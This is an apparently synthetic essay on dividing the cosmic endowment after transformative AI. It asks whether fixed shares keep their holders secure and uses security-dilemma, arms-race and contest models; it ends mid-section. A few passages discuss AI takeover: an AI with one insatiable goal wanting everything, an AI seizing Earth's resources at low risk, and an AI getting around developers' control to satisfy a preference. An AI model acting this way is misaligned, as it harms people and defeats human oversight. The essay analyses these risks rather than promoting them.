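# Security needs and unlimited demands for resources after transformative AI

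## Why a generous share of space may not make its owner safe

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. How to divide it has become a practical question because many researchers expect transformative AI, which would change the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Such AI could design and build the machines needed to settle other star systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, lists races to grab resources beyond Earth among the problems that could follow if AI squeezed a century of technological progress into a few years.

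Anyone who proposes a division of these resources has to decide how much each recipient needs. A very small share may be enough for comfort but not for safety, so the common answer that recipients need very little because the total is so large may be wrong.

### How much there is, and how little people may want

The expansion of space limits what anyone can reach. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that light leaving Earth today can never get beyond a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. Less than 5 percent of the galaxies that astronomers can now observe lie within reach, but that still leaves about 20 billion galaxies, with at least 10²¹ stars. Ord's limits assume the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion keeps accelerating, and he notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*,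 an online essay about humanity's future alongside superintelligent AI, gives a lower figure of about 4 billion galaxies, taken from a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg.

The choice of estimate barely affects the argument about comfort. Dividing 10²¹ stars equally among ten billion people would give each person 100 billion stars. If only one star in a million were set aside for personal use, each person would still get 100,000. With the lower galaxy count, these figures would be about a fifth as large.

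A preference is satiable if a finite amount of resources can satisfy it fully or almost fully. The desires for food, shelter and medical care are likely examples. The satiability claim is that most of what people want for themselves is satiable, so everyone alive could have all of it with nearly all of the cosmos left for other uses.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, uses a simple mathematical model to make a related argument. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2024) considers two parties who value resources logarithmically, so that each doubling is worth the same. Suppose each holds half of a fixed stock. A party that raises its share from 50 to 90 percent gains the logarithm of 1.8, or about 0.59. Now suppose the stock grows a thousandfold. A party that keeps its half gains about 6.9, and a party that ends up with 90 percent gains about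 7.5. Sharing equally therefore gives each party more than nine-tenths of the gain it could get by seizing the larger share, without the risk of a war. Drexler concedes that logarithmic value isn't enough to support the argument, because moving from 50 to 90 percent is worth the same 0.59 however large the stock is. He adds that perspective matters too, since someone living on $100,000 a year would care a lot about getting $200,000, and much less about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million.

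Even the desire for comfort may not be satiable. People today are far richer than their ancestors, but they don't obviously give away a larger share of their income. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* accepts that a good life takes few resources, but points out that a small share limits how far a mind can grow and how long a person or civilization can last after the stars burn out. Someone who wants to live as long as physics allows may want a great deal. But how much they want depends on physics and their own preferences, regardless of how much their neighbors have.

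Safety may be a relative need, meaning that how much a party needs depends on what others hold. If one party holds nine times as much as another, and both holdings grow a thousandfold, the first still holds nine times as much. A person, faction or AI system whose safety depends on that ratio is as exposed after the growth as before it, even though it is richer. The usual mistake is to judge a share by its absolute size, as when a proposal specifies how many stars each recipient gets but not how many its neighbors get.

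### A need with no fixed size: the two-power standard

In 1889 Britain made its naval needs relative by adopting the "two-power standard", which required the Royal Navy to be at least equal to the next two navies combined. The rule set no fixed number of ships, so if those two navies doubled, the British requirement doubled too, even if British trade, coasts and colonies hadn't changed.

At first the rule looked manageable. UK Parliament's *British and Foreign Navies* records what Lord George Hamilton, who ran the navy as First Lord of the Admiralty, said about foreign shipbuilding in 1890. Since the new program began, he said, France had started four coast-defense ironclads, two armored cruisers and a torpedo cruiser, and had dropped a large ironclad. Russia had started two ironclad battleships. He still calculated that Britain would match any two foreign navies by 1894.

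Perlego's *Naval and Arms Race*, a book extract, dates the first modern arms race from Britain's 1889 naval bill, and by 1914 Britain's yearly naval spending had more than tripled. The growth of rival fleets doesn't explain all of that increase. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, fear of France and Russia, worldwide commitments and the search for new technology all drove British building until well after 1906. German shipbuilding became a main concern only after the German navy bills of 1906 and 1908, the second of which set a pace of four capital ships a year.

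The planners of 1889 also had the wrong rivals in mind. The Churchill Archives Centre notes that they expected to face France and Russia, and possibly the United States later, and didn't take Germany seriously. By the time Germany mattered, Japan had destroyed Russian sea power and Britain had drawn closer to France and Russia. Part of Britain's need for ships therefore went away without Britain building any, which shows that a need measured against rivals can shrink through political change as well as grow when those rivals build ships.

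A harder problem with the rule is that at most one power can meet it as long as a third navy exists. If navy A is at least as large as B and C together, and B is at least as large as A and C together, adding the two conditions shows that C must be zero. This wasn't a problem for Britain, which wanted the standard only for itself. But the rule won't work for someone dividing the cosmos among many recipients and hoping to make all of them safe.

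### The security dilemma and the offense-defense balance

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why one side's search for safety so often makes others less safe. It contrasts states with householders, who can put bars on their windows without alarming their neighbors. A state that builds up its forces usually does alarm its neighbors, because the same forces could attack them. They respond by building up their own forces, and all of them may end up less safe than before. This security dilemma can arise even among states that only want to keep what they have.

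The Royal Navy is one of Jervis's examples. A fleet strong enough to keep Britain's sea lanes open could also raid any coast, stop any country's trade and cut off its colonies. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. The German fleet was a weapon against Britain, but the Germans knew that in any quarrel their colonies and trade were at Britain's mercy.

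According to Jervis, how bad the dilemma gets depends on two things. One is the offense-defense balance, which compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of stopping it. He asks whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defense to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose 50 cents is enough. If a rival spends an extra $100, the state responds with $50, the rival (who can't be sure what the $50 is for) responds with $25, and the race dies out after the two have spent about $200 in total. If offsetting a dollar takes two dollars, the responses grow to $200, $400, and $800, and the race stops only when one side runs out of money or starts a war. Jervis separately asks whether existing forces make it better to strike first or to wait. If striking first is better, even a peaceful state has a reason to attack in a crisis.

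The other variable is whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If they can, a state can arm for defense without frightening its neighbors, and others can recognize an aggressor by what it builds. Together the two variables give four cases.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offensive from defensive forces** | The most dangerous case. Peaceful states arm like aggressors, and striking first pays. | The dilemma exists but is milder. States of similar size can probably all be safe. |
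| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states get a warning and must watch closely. | The safest case. Peaceful states have no reason to build offensive forces. |

Jervis thinks most of history comes closest to the top right. In his account, European leaders before the First World War believed they were in something like the top left, where speed and attack would decide the war. The trenches and machine guns of the day would have put them in the bottom right had they understood the technology. Beliefs about the balance between attack and defence can do as much damage as the balance itself. This is a worry for settlements in space, because nobody has fought a war there to learn from.

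Two of his qualifications bear on unequal shares. He writes that a strong enough defense would make aggression next to impossible if the states are roughly equal in size. He also says that it is next to impossible for every state in a system to be able to hold off several others at once, so each needs to expect that allies will help it and that few states will join its attackers. But he also observes that where defense has the advantage, small states can hold off larger ones, or at least make the losses from conquest outweigh the gains. His framework therefore doesn't settle whether a small holder is safe beside a very large one, because that depends on how strong the defense is and how much larger the other holder is.

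### Drexler's answer

Drexler claims in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that defense can be stable even when resources are very unequal, and that one actor's resources need not threaten another's security. If he is right, a generous fixed share would be enough to keep its owner safe. But he asserts this in a few lines and leaves a deep exploration of security outside the article's scope, though he says the topic is central to whether the futures he hopes for can come about.

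Drexler has since supplied part of the argument in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*. His *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024) relies mainly on the quantity of defenses. Drexler argues that advanced AI would let states design and deploy defensive systems quickly and on an enormous scale, while inspection arrangements would let each side check what the other has built. A setting is defense-dominant when defending costs far less than attacking. In a footnote, he calls the idea of "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that the two sides deploy at about the same scale, and he expects massive asymmetries to become feasible.

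This answer is reasonable for two great powers that have agreed to it, but less convincing for a small holder next to a huge one. Drexler's argument depends on there being far more defense than offense in the world, and a rival with a thousand times the resources could reverse that balance. Inspection would reveal the buildup, but the small holder would then need allies, or existing defenses strong enough to survive an attack.

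Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) applies Jervis's framework, arguing that AI-designed defenses and verification would move the great powers from Jervis's most dangerous case to his safest. In its model, two rivals face the same payoffs. Each gets 95 if both cooperate, the winner gets 100 and the loser minus 100 if one dominates, and the outcome is deeply uncertain if both try to dominate. The model doesn't include holders with very unequal resources. On whether defense can win, Drexler offers what he calls a truism, that properly positioned advanced AI resources can thwart anything, but this presumably includes a defense. His example is AI systems that monitor gene synthesis everywhere to stop an engineered pandemic. That requires access to the rival's laboratories, which a weak party can't get by itself.

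Drexler states his position most plainly in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of these essays. He writes that having vast resources doesn't threaten anyone unless the owner uses them against someone. He says a lasting escape from the security dilemma requires confidence that defenses can work and verification that others aren't poised to strike. In a footnote he allows that deterrence might work without verification, but calls it fragile. With those conditions the claim is plausible but much weaker than the original, because the small holder's safety now depends on facts about weapons and on what its rivals will let it inspect. None of the four essays estimates how much defense a small holder would need against a much larger one, or works through the case of holdings spread across many stars.

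### What would decide it

Someone who has to judge a proposed division needs to find out the following, in this order:

1. What the proposal means by "safe": against whom, for how long, and with what chance of failure.
2. How the need grows as rivals' holdings grow. This depends on the defense ratio (what a defender must spend to withstand one unit of attack) and on how much of its wealth a rival can bring to bear on one target. If the need levels off, Drexler is right about unequal shares. If it keeps rising in step with what rivals hold, no fixed share is enough.
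3. Whether attack or defense is cheaper at the distances involved. The answer may differ between neighbors in the Solar System and neighbors in different galaxies, where distance may favor the defender.
4. Which threats would get through however much the owner spent.
5. Whether some collective arrangement could protect all the recipients at once, since they can't all outbuild one another.
6. How much of the endowment to set aside for security, and who should control it.

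## Decide what counts as safe, for how long and against whom

Whether a share of space is big enough to keep its owner safe depends on what "safe" means. The political scientist David Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, defines security as "a low probability of damage to acquired values". He adapted this from Arnold Wolfers, who had written of an absence of threats. Baldwin's change means that a party can be safe while threats remain. Building codes don't prevent earthquakes, for example, but they lower the chance that one will destroy a house.

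Baldwin thinks such a general definition is of little use until someone specifies details such as whose values, which values, how much security, against which threats and for how long. If a proposal leaves these details out, the amount of safety it calls for can grow without anyone noticing.

### Five standards

A recipient of space resources might want any of five things.

| Standard | What it requires | Can all parties meet it at once? |
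|---|---|---|
| **Staying alive** | The party goes on existing. | Yes, if defenses can stop attacks. |
| **Keeping one's holdings** | Nobody takes what the party has. | Yes, if defenses can stop attacks and no two parties claim the same thing. |
| **Freedom from coercion** | Nobody can make the party obey by threatening it. | Yes, if each can withstand threats and none insists on being able to threaten the others. |
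| **Parity** | The party holds at least as much as any other. | Only if all hold exactly the same. |
| **Superiority** | The party holds more than any other. | No. At most one can. |

Two rivals can't both have superiority, whatever weapons they use and however many there are, because each would need more than the other. Three parties can't all have parity either if two might combine against the third, because equal parties would each hold only half as much as the other two together. The two-power standard has the same problem.

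A guarantee of survival may protect very little. A conqueror could leave a population alive but take everything it owns, and a party could keep all its stars for a billion years but have to obey a neighbor.

Neither parity nor superiority in holdings guarantees that a party survives, keeps what it has or stays free. Two equal parties are both in danger if whoever strikes first wins. But a smaller party can be safe where defense has the advantage, as Jervis observed. A George Washington University summary of work by the political scientist Charles Glaser lists great distances and capable nuclear forces as conditions that favor defense.

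People often start by arguing that they need to survive and end by demanding superiority, without acknowledging the change. They reason that to survive, they must be able to defeat any attack. Their strongest rival might attack with everything it has, so they need to be as strong as it is. They might have underestimated it, so they also need a margin, which makes them superior. This reasoning assumes that a rival can send everything it has against one target, that stopping an attack takes as many resources as making one, and that a margin of safety has to come from owning more. Any of these assumptions could be false. The sign of this reasoning in a proposal is a demand for more than anyone else gets, justified only by the need to survive.

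Fiammenghi's *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* describes a dispute between two schools. Offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer contend that the international system gives states reason to accumulate power. Defensive realists answer that most states are fairly secure most of the time, so expansion is often futile and can make a state less safe. Baldwin objects to building either view into the definition of security. He points out that if states "compete" for security, the winner could end up surrounded by insecure neighbors, and insecure neighbors aren't obviously good ones. His definition allows for the security dilemma without making it inevitable.

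### How long the safety has to last

The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz wrote that states can pursue other goals only once their survival is assured. Baldwin replies that nobody's survival is ever fully assured, so the question is how much assurance is enough. For a party that could live a very long time, the answer depends heavily on the period considered.

Suppose a party faces the same small chance *h* of destruction every year. Its chance of surviving for *T* years is then exp(−*hT*), which shrinks toward zero as *T* grows. For a 99 percent chance of survival, *hT* can't exceed about 0.01.

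| Period | Highest yearly risk that leaves a 99% chance of survival | Chance of survival at a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 1 million | 37% |
| 1 million years | 1 in 100 million | Practically zero |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 100 billion | Practically zero |

A party that hopes to live for a billion years needs a yearly risk ten million times lower than one that plans for a century, even if its rivals never add weapons. How much more defense it needs depends on how much each addition reduces the risk. If doubling the defense only halves the risk, the party needs about ten million times as much. If each added unit of defense cuts the risk by a fixed factor, it needs only a little more.

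Backup copies can provide lasting safety with resources that grow only slowly. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, imagine a being that keeps copies of itself in different places and replaces any that are lost. If each copy has a chance µ of being destroyed in a given year, and the copies' fates are independent, the chance of losing all *N* copies in that year is µ to the power *N*. They prove that the number of copies only has to grow with the logarithm of time to leave some chance of surviving forever. For example, suppose each copy has a yearly risk of 1 percent, and the being starts with two copies and adds one whenever its age in years reaches a power of ten (10, 100, 1,000 and so on). Its total chance of ever losing every copy is about 0.1 percent, and in year one billion it needs 11 copies.

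An infinite future can contain a finite amount of risk. *Survival Strategies* (2008) measures this in "years at risk". If the yearly risk falls by 40 percent each year, the total risk over all future time equals that of 2.5 years at the starting level. A definition of safety should therefore limit the total risk over the whole period. A fixed yearly limit would rule out a dangerous first century followed by a very safe future, even though that path might be worth accepting.

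The copying result depends on the copies being independent, which Sandberg and Armstrong call very hard to achieve. They expect dangers that hit all the copies together to matter most in the end, and they mention that a large collection of backups could tempt terrorists. A hostile rival is one of these dangers, because it can search for every copy and destroy them all at once. Surviving for a very long time may therefore take few resources if the only threats are accidents, but many if there are enemies. Copying also doesn't help someone keep holdings such as stars, which can't be backed up.

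### The surplus argument

Baldwin argues that a rational policymaker increases security spending only while another unit does more good there than elsewhere. On Earth this rule limits military budgets, because even a country under siege needs food and housing. It may set no limit for a party that already has all the comfort it wants. Such a party has no other use for its remaining resources, so even a weak desire for more safety would lead it to spend them all on defense. This surplus argument shares the satiability claim's premise that comfort takes few resources, but concludes that the rest would go to defense instead of being shared.

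*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the broader argument that an AI system with many goals needs only one insatiable goal to want everything else in the universe. Similarly, a person's desire for oxygen can be satisfied, but their desire to improve the world probably can't, so their preferences as a whole are insatiable. Safety could create insatiable demand in two ways. The AI might never be certain that it had achieved a goal, and might keep using resources to become slightly more certain. Or it might want to protect something until the end of time, and build defenses in case distant aliens arrive millions of years from now. Even an AI that only wanted to paint a car red could keep fortifying the car to prevent anyone from ever painting it blue.

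This is a good reason to doubt that a party will ever run out of uses for resources, but a weaker reason to expect it to put all of them into defense. Once a party is very safe, more defense adds almost no safety, so a party with even a faint interest in art, science or other people's welfare would do better to use the resources for that. More defense can also make a party less safe, by frightening rivals into attacking or giving them a more tempting target, and at that point even a party that cared only about safety would stop adding it.

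### Using more is different from fighting for more

A party can want more resources without being willing to risk death for them. Suppose its chance of loss is 1/(1+*d*), where *d* is its defense, measured so that one unit gives even odds of survival. With 99 units the chance of loss is 1 percent, and with 999 units it is 0.1 percent. The party should take the extra 900 units if they are free.

Now suppose it has to fight for them, with a chance *r* of dying in the attempt. Its probability of survival is 0.99 if it doesn't fight and (1−*r*) × 0.999 if it does, so fighting is worthwhile only if *r* is below about 0.9 percent. The next tenfold increase, to 9,999 units, would justify a risk of only about 0.09 percent. Even perfect safety isn't worth more than a 1 percent risk of death to someone whose risk is already 1 percent. An actor with an insatiable desire for safety can therefore still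 be very cautious about war.

However, this caution protects only those who can fight back. A party that could seize its neighbor's stars with a 0.1 percent risk of dying would gain by attacking. *If Anyone Builds It* relies on this kind of imbalance. An AI powerful enough to take Earth's resources at little risk doesn't have to choose between those and the resources elsewhere.

A party also has less reason for caution if it expects its risk to rise. The calculation assumes that a party that stays at peace keeps its 1 percent risk. If it expects a growing rival to raise that to 20 percent, it should accept almost a 20 percent risk of death now to reach 999 units. An initially peaceful division could become dangerous because one holder grows faster than another, even if neither wants the other's stars for their own sake.

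In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, makes a related distinction about AI systems under development. It argues that when an unintended preference takes little to satisfy, the danger comes from situations where getting around the developers' control is the best way to satisfy it, rather than from the preference itself. The post compares this to hunger, since most people aren't thieves but would steal if they had no other way to eat. The post focuses on an AI that mostly wants to help and can't yet plausibly overpower its developers, so it doesn't show that a far more powerful system would settle for a small offer.

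### Who the rivals are

A recipient may need protection from several kinds of rival, and a share that is safe against one may not be safe against another.

- **Persons.** Most hold little, but there are billions of them, and some may come to live long enough to care about very distant dangers.
- **Factions.** These can merge after the division. A recipient that is safe from each of nine neighbors separately may not be safe from all nine together.
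- **AI systems.** New ones can appear after the division, whether or not the law lets them own anything. If Anyone Builds It points out that an AI could see even harmless humans as a threat, because they might build a rival superintelligence.
- **Outside civilizations.** Nobody knows whether any exist within reach, so nobody can measure a share against what they hold. All the recipients would face this threat together, though, so they might share the cost of meeting it.

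With these details filled in, safety might mean that each recipient has at least a 99 percent chance of keeping its holdings for a million years against any coalition that controls up to half of the rest of the endowment. People could object to every one of these numbers, but stating them makes it clear where they disagree.

### Telling fear from greed

A recipient also needs to know what its rivals want. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024, in Foreign Affairs) distinguishes states that expand out of greed from those that expand out of insecurity. The standard advice is to deter greedy states but to both deter and reassure insecure ones, because deterrence alone can make them feel more threatened (the security dilemma).

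A state that wants security can look greedy to others. Glaser describes how a state may build up its army for extra protection, and its rival may see the buildup as excessive and mistake it for greed. He thinks China saw Barack Obama's "pivot to Asia" this way because it already considered American forces in the region sufficient for their stated purposes.

This misreading could be worse in space. A party that wants to be safe for a billion years will arm far beyond what looks reasonable to a neighbor who thinks in centuries. If the surplus argument is right, a frightened party may also claim every unclaimed star it can reach, just as a greedy one would.

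In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Andrew Kydd (2000) argues that a trustworthy party can still reassure another by taking a risk that an untrustworthy party wouldn't take. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain his model with simple payoffs. Two parties each choose whether to cooperate, and neither knows if the other is benign or hostile. Both types get 0 if neither party cooperates, and both lose 1 if they cooperate and the other exploits them. A benign party gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other, while a hostile party gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting the other. They play twice, with different stakes in each round.

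Cooperation in the first round shows that a party is benign only if the stakes are large enough that a hostile party would exploit the other at once, instead of cooperating to win trust and exploit it later, but small enough that a benign party would still risk cooperating. With these payoffs, if each party thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other is benign, the first-round stakes must be between 40 and about 67 percent of the second-round stakes. The range shrinks as that chance falls, to between 20 and 25 percent when the chance is 10 percent, but it never disappears.

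In this two-round version, a token gesture proves nothing about a party's intentions, because a party that hopes to take a galaxy later can easily leave one star alone now. Kydd proposes building trust in steps, raising the stakes as the parties learn about each other. These steps could include cutting forces that could attack, building defenses that can't be used to attack, and passing up easy chances to expand. Passing up easy expansion may be a poor test in space, because a fearful party that wants every bit of extra safety would also find it hard to do.

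When Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory, people identified benign partners best at intermediate stakes, as expected. But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts, and low initial trust hurt cooperation more than it predicts. Even the best signals left a lot of doubt. Human subjects may be a poor guide to how AI systems would behave, but the result is a reason not to assume that peaceful parties will always recognize each other.

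Rosato is more pessimistic. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), he argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behavior reliably reveals its intentions, though Glaser and Kydd disputed this in a published reply. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (2026), he claims that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If he is right, a recipient can't count on learning what its rivals want and has to plan for what they could do.

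Glaser himself thinks many states are both greedy and insecure, probably including the main rivals of the United States today. Such a state may attack out of greed if its rival shows restraint, or out of fear if its rival strengthens its deterrent. Glaser expects that even purely defensive weapons would alarm China if Taiwan deployed them, because China regards the island as its own and the weapons would make it harder to take. Two recipients who claimed the same star system would have the same problem, so neither could reassure the other just by giving up offensive weapons.

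## Calculate how the need grows with what rivals hold

The resources a party needs to be safe from a rival depend on the rival's resources, *R*, and two other numbers. The defense ratio, *k*, is the amount the defender needs to withstand each unit of resources used to attack it. The deliverable fraction, *f*, is the share of the rival's resources it can use against one target. The rival can attack with *f* × *R*, so the defender needs *k* × *f* × *R*.

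Suppose the rival holds a million units and can deliver 1 percent of them, and stopping each attacking unit takes a tenth of a unit from the defender. The attack is then 10,000 units and the defender needs 1,000, which is a thousandth of what the rival holds. Even a much poorer defender could supply that, but whether it stays safe depends on how *k* and *f* change as the rival gets richer.

### Three shapes of need

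The need is **fixed** when extra wealth doesn't help the rival. If a party lives in a refuge that nobody can find, *f* is zero and the party needs resources only to stay hidden. The need is also fixed if every attack has to come through a gap that admits a limited number of attackers at once, because *f* then falls as fast as *R* rises. A fixed share is enough to meet this need. A hidden party's need might not stay fixed, though, since a richer rival can search more places.

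If *k* and *f* stay the same, the need is **proportional** to the rival's holdings, so a thousandfold increase in the holdings increases the need a thousandfold. Defense dominance makes the need small, but it still grows in proportion to what the rival holds. In the example above, lowering *k* from 0.1 to 0.001 cuts the need from 1,000 units to 10, but it rises to 10,000 if the rival has a thousand times as much.

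Even when defense takes fewer resources than attack, the amount a defender needs still grows with what its rivals hold. People often overlook this and conclude that a fixed amount will be enough. A proposal makes this mistake if it cites defense's advantage and then promises each recipient a certain number of stars. The advantage only supports a relative promise, such as a minimum percentage of what the neighbors hold.

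In a security dilemma, each party's defenses lead its rivals to add to their own. If each response is at least as large as the increase that prompted it, no level of arms satisfies everyone.

A need for safety is "unbounded" here if it has no ceiling independent of what rivals have. No party can use an infinite amount of resources on safety, because physical resources are finite. Proportional and runaway needs are both unbounded, but only a runaway need is certain to use up all available resources.

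### Arms that provoke more arms

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote a pair of equations for arms races. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets them out. Three things determine how fast a country's arms grow:

- a reaction, which adds arms in proportion to what the rival has;
- "fatigue", which slows growth in proportion to what the country already has;
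- a "grievance", which adds a constant amount whatever the rival has.

A country's arms stop changing when these cancel out. Measured relative to fatigue, this happens when it has *a* plus *k* times its rival's arms, where *a* is the amount it would want if the rival had none. This assumes the rival could deliver all its arms, so *f* is 1. If two equal parties follow this rule, each settles at *x* = *a* + *kx*, which gives *x* = *a*/(1−*k*).

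| *k* | Where two equal parties settle |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11*a* |
| 0.5 | 2*a* |
| 0.9 | 10*a* |
| 1 or more | They never settle |

Jervis's two examples fit this pattern. The race with *k* = 0.5 died out, and the race with *k* = 2 kept growing.

The two parties can have different values of *k*, and the race settles if the product of those values is below 1. A party that needs two units for each unit its rival holds can reach a stable balance with a rival that needs only 0.4, because the product is 0.8. But the balance requires large holdings, 15*a* for the first party and 7*a* for the second.

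An arms race is harder to settle when more parties take part. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair of them is stable. For example, if three equal parties each have a *k* of 0.6, any two of them alone would settle at 2.5*a* each. But if each party arms against the other two combined, it needs 1.2 times what either rival has, and the race never ends.

If each of *n* equal parties guards against all the others combined, the amount each needs levels off at *a*/(1−*k*(*n*−1)). At *k* = 0.1, that is 2*a* with six parties and 10*a* with ten. With eleven, the amount grows without limit, even though each party can stop an attack with a tenth of the resources the attacker uses. To prevent such a race among ten billion recipients, *k* would have to be below about one in ten billion.

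That last figure is too pessimistic for most real divisions. Few parties would insist on being able to defeat everyone else at once, and a rival on the far side of the reachable universe could deliver only a small part of its arms. If *f* is the fraction a rival can deliver, the condition becomes *k* × *f* × (*n*−1) < 1, and *f* may be tiny for most pairs. The model also counts every weapon as a threat. If observers can tell defensive forces from offensive ones, as in the safest of Jervis's four cases, a party can add defenses without provoking a response.

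Richardson said that his equations only describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and the historical evidence for them is weak. He tested them on the military spending of the two alliances between 1908 and 1914, which grew exponentially, as the model allows. But Smith points out that spending could also grow that way because of pressures inside each country, or because both sides are responding to a third party. Surveys of later work found little evidence of stable equations like Richardson's. India and Pakistan looked like a better case from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

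The equations are therefore a poor way to forecast what particular states will do, but they are more useful for checking whether a division could be stable. If *k* is too high for the number of parties, no set of holdings can give all of them what they say they need, however wisely they behave. They can fix this only by lowering *k* or *f*, or by wanting less.

### What an attacker would be willing to spend

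So far the calculation has assumed that a rival attacks with everything it can deliver. A rival that weighs the resources it would use against what it could win would commit less to a small prize than to a large one. The economist Gordon Tullock modeled this as a contest in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total resources committed. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) applies the model to wars, lawsuits, strikes and sibling rivalry.

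Suppose two sides spend *x* and *y* on a contest for a prize worth *V*, and the first side's expected winnings are *V* × *x*/(*x*+*y*). One more unit of spending raises those winnings by *V* × *y*/(*x*+*y*)², so the first side should keep spending until that increase falls to 1. If the sides are equal, *x* equals *y* and each spends *V*/4, so together they use up half the value of the prize.

*Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes, solves the version where one side's spending is more effective. If each unit of defense is as effective as *t* units of attack, both sides spend *tV*/(1+*t*)², and the defender's chance of losing is 1/(1+*t*).

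| *t* | What each side spends | Chance that the defender loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.3% of *V* | 91% |
| 1 | 25% of *V* | 50% |
| 10 | 8.3% of *V* | 9% |
| 100 | 1% of *V* | 1% |

Better defenses reduce the share of its resources that a party must devote to security, but the amount it needs still grows in proportion to its holdings. A party that owns a thousand times as many stars is a target worth a thousand times as much, so it must devote a thousand times as many resources to protecting them. It can do so because the share stays the same, but a fixed amount set when its holdings were small will become inadequate as they grow.

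An online essay, *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance*, makes a similar point with drones. If $10,000 of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the carrier's owner would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than $10 billion. The essay concludes that shifts in favor of attack partly correct themselves, because owners can afford more defense when more is at risk. That is reasonable if a countermeasure exists. But an owner who paid even $1 billion would spend 100,000 times as much as the attacker, and would have to pay again if the attacker found another cheap weapon.

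Low spending doesn't prove that anyone is safe. Both sides spend 8.3 percent of the prize when defense is ten times as effective as attack. They spend the same when attack is ten times as effective as defense, because the defender then has little reason to try. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds a related pattern in a model where two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defense has a large advantage, since they can deter attacks with little spending on arms. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily and their wars are large. When attack has a very large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be shorter and cheaper.

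The contest formula also shows that *k* depends on how safe the defender wants to be. If defense is *t* times as effective as attack, a defender needs (1−*p*)/(*pt*) units for each attacking unit to hold its chance of losing to *p*. With *t* at 10, *k* is 0.1 only if the defender accepts an even chance of losing. Cutting that chance to 1 percent raises *k* to 9.9, about 100 times as high. Even with *t* at 100, a 1 percent chance of losing requires a *k* of 0.99, which would put two equal parties on the edge of a runaway race.

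#### Does the rival's wealth matter at all?

The rival's wealth doesn't appear in the formula for spending, and the lecture notes call this the paradox of power. If the two sides fight equally well, a poor nation that can afford to spend *V*/4 gets as much from the contest as a rich one. A nation that can't afford this spends all it has and does worse. With 1 percent of *V* to spend, it would have a 10 percent chance of winning.

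A very rich neighbor wouldn't use up a galaxy's resources to capture a star, so the star's owner would only need defenses in proportion to the star's value. This is the best support for Drexler's claim that one actor's resources need not threaten another's security.

This argument assumes that the neighbor has something better to do with its resources. According to the surplus argument, a party that already has all the comfort it wants may have no better use for them. Suppose the neighbor values each unit it spends at only a thousandth of what the defender does. If defense is ten times as effective as attack, the neighbor does best by spending almost ten times what the prize is worth to its owner. The defender does best by spending about 1 percent of its holdings and accepting a 99 percent chance of losing.

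A neighbor might also attack to remove a possible future threat, even if it doesn't want the defender's stars. The value of those stars then doesn't limit how much the neighbor would commit to the attack. A small holder is therefore safe beside a rich one only if the rich one still expects to lose a lot in a war, or if enough of the rich one's wealth is too far away to use in the attack.

#### Contests that nobody enters

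Peace is also impossible in Tullock's model, because if one side spends nothing, the other can win the whole prize by spending a tiny amount. Hirshleifer considers this a crucial flaw and proposes that the chance of winning should depend on the difference between the two sides' spending, not the ratio. Under this rule, a side that spends nothing still has some chance of keeping something. Hirshleifer thinks the ratio form suits an open battlefield with full information, while the difference form suits wars with sanctuaries and refuges, poor information, or a victor who gets tired or distracted.

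In Hirshleifer's example, two sides compete for a prize worth 100, and the sensitivity of the outcome to each unit of difference in spending is 0.04. Neither gains by spending the first unit, so both spend nothing and each expects 50. In a second example, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more spends about 66, while the other spends nothing and still gets a 6.7 percent share.

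Refuges can thus make peace possible, but peace also depends on the size of the prize, *V*. The first unit of spending is worth sensitivity × *V*/4 to the side that spends it. In the first example this is exactly 1, so spending the unit brings no net gain. If the prize grew to 1,000 and nothing else changed, the first unit would be worth 10, and each side would have a reason to arm. Two parties that left each other alone when they were poor might therefore start arming after a windfall.

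### When both sides grow

The proportional formula assumes that *k* stays the same however large the forces are, as do many definitions of the offense-defense balance. Under this assumption, a state that needs $3 million of forces to defeat $1 million of defenses needs $6 million to defeat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this assumption often fails. In their models, growth in both sides' forces first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

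#### Ground invasions

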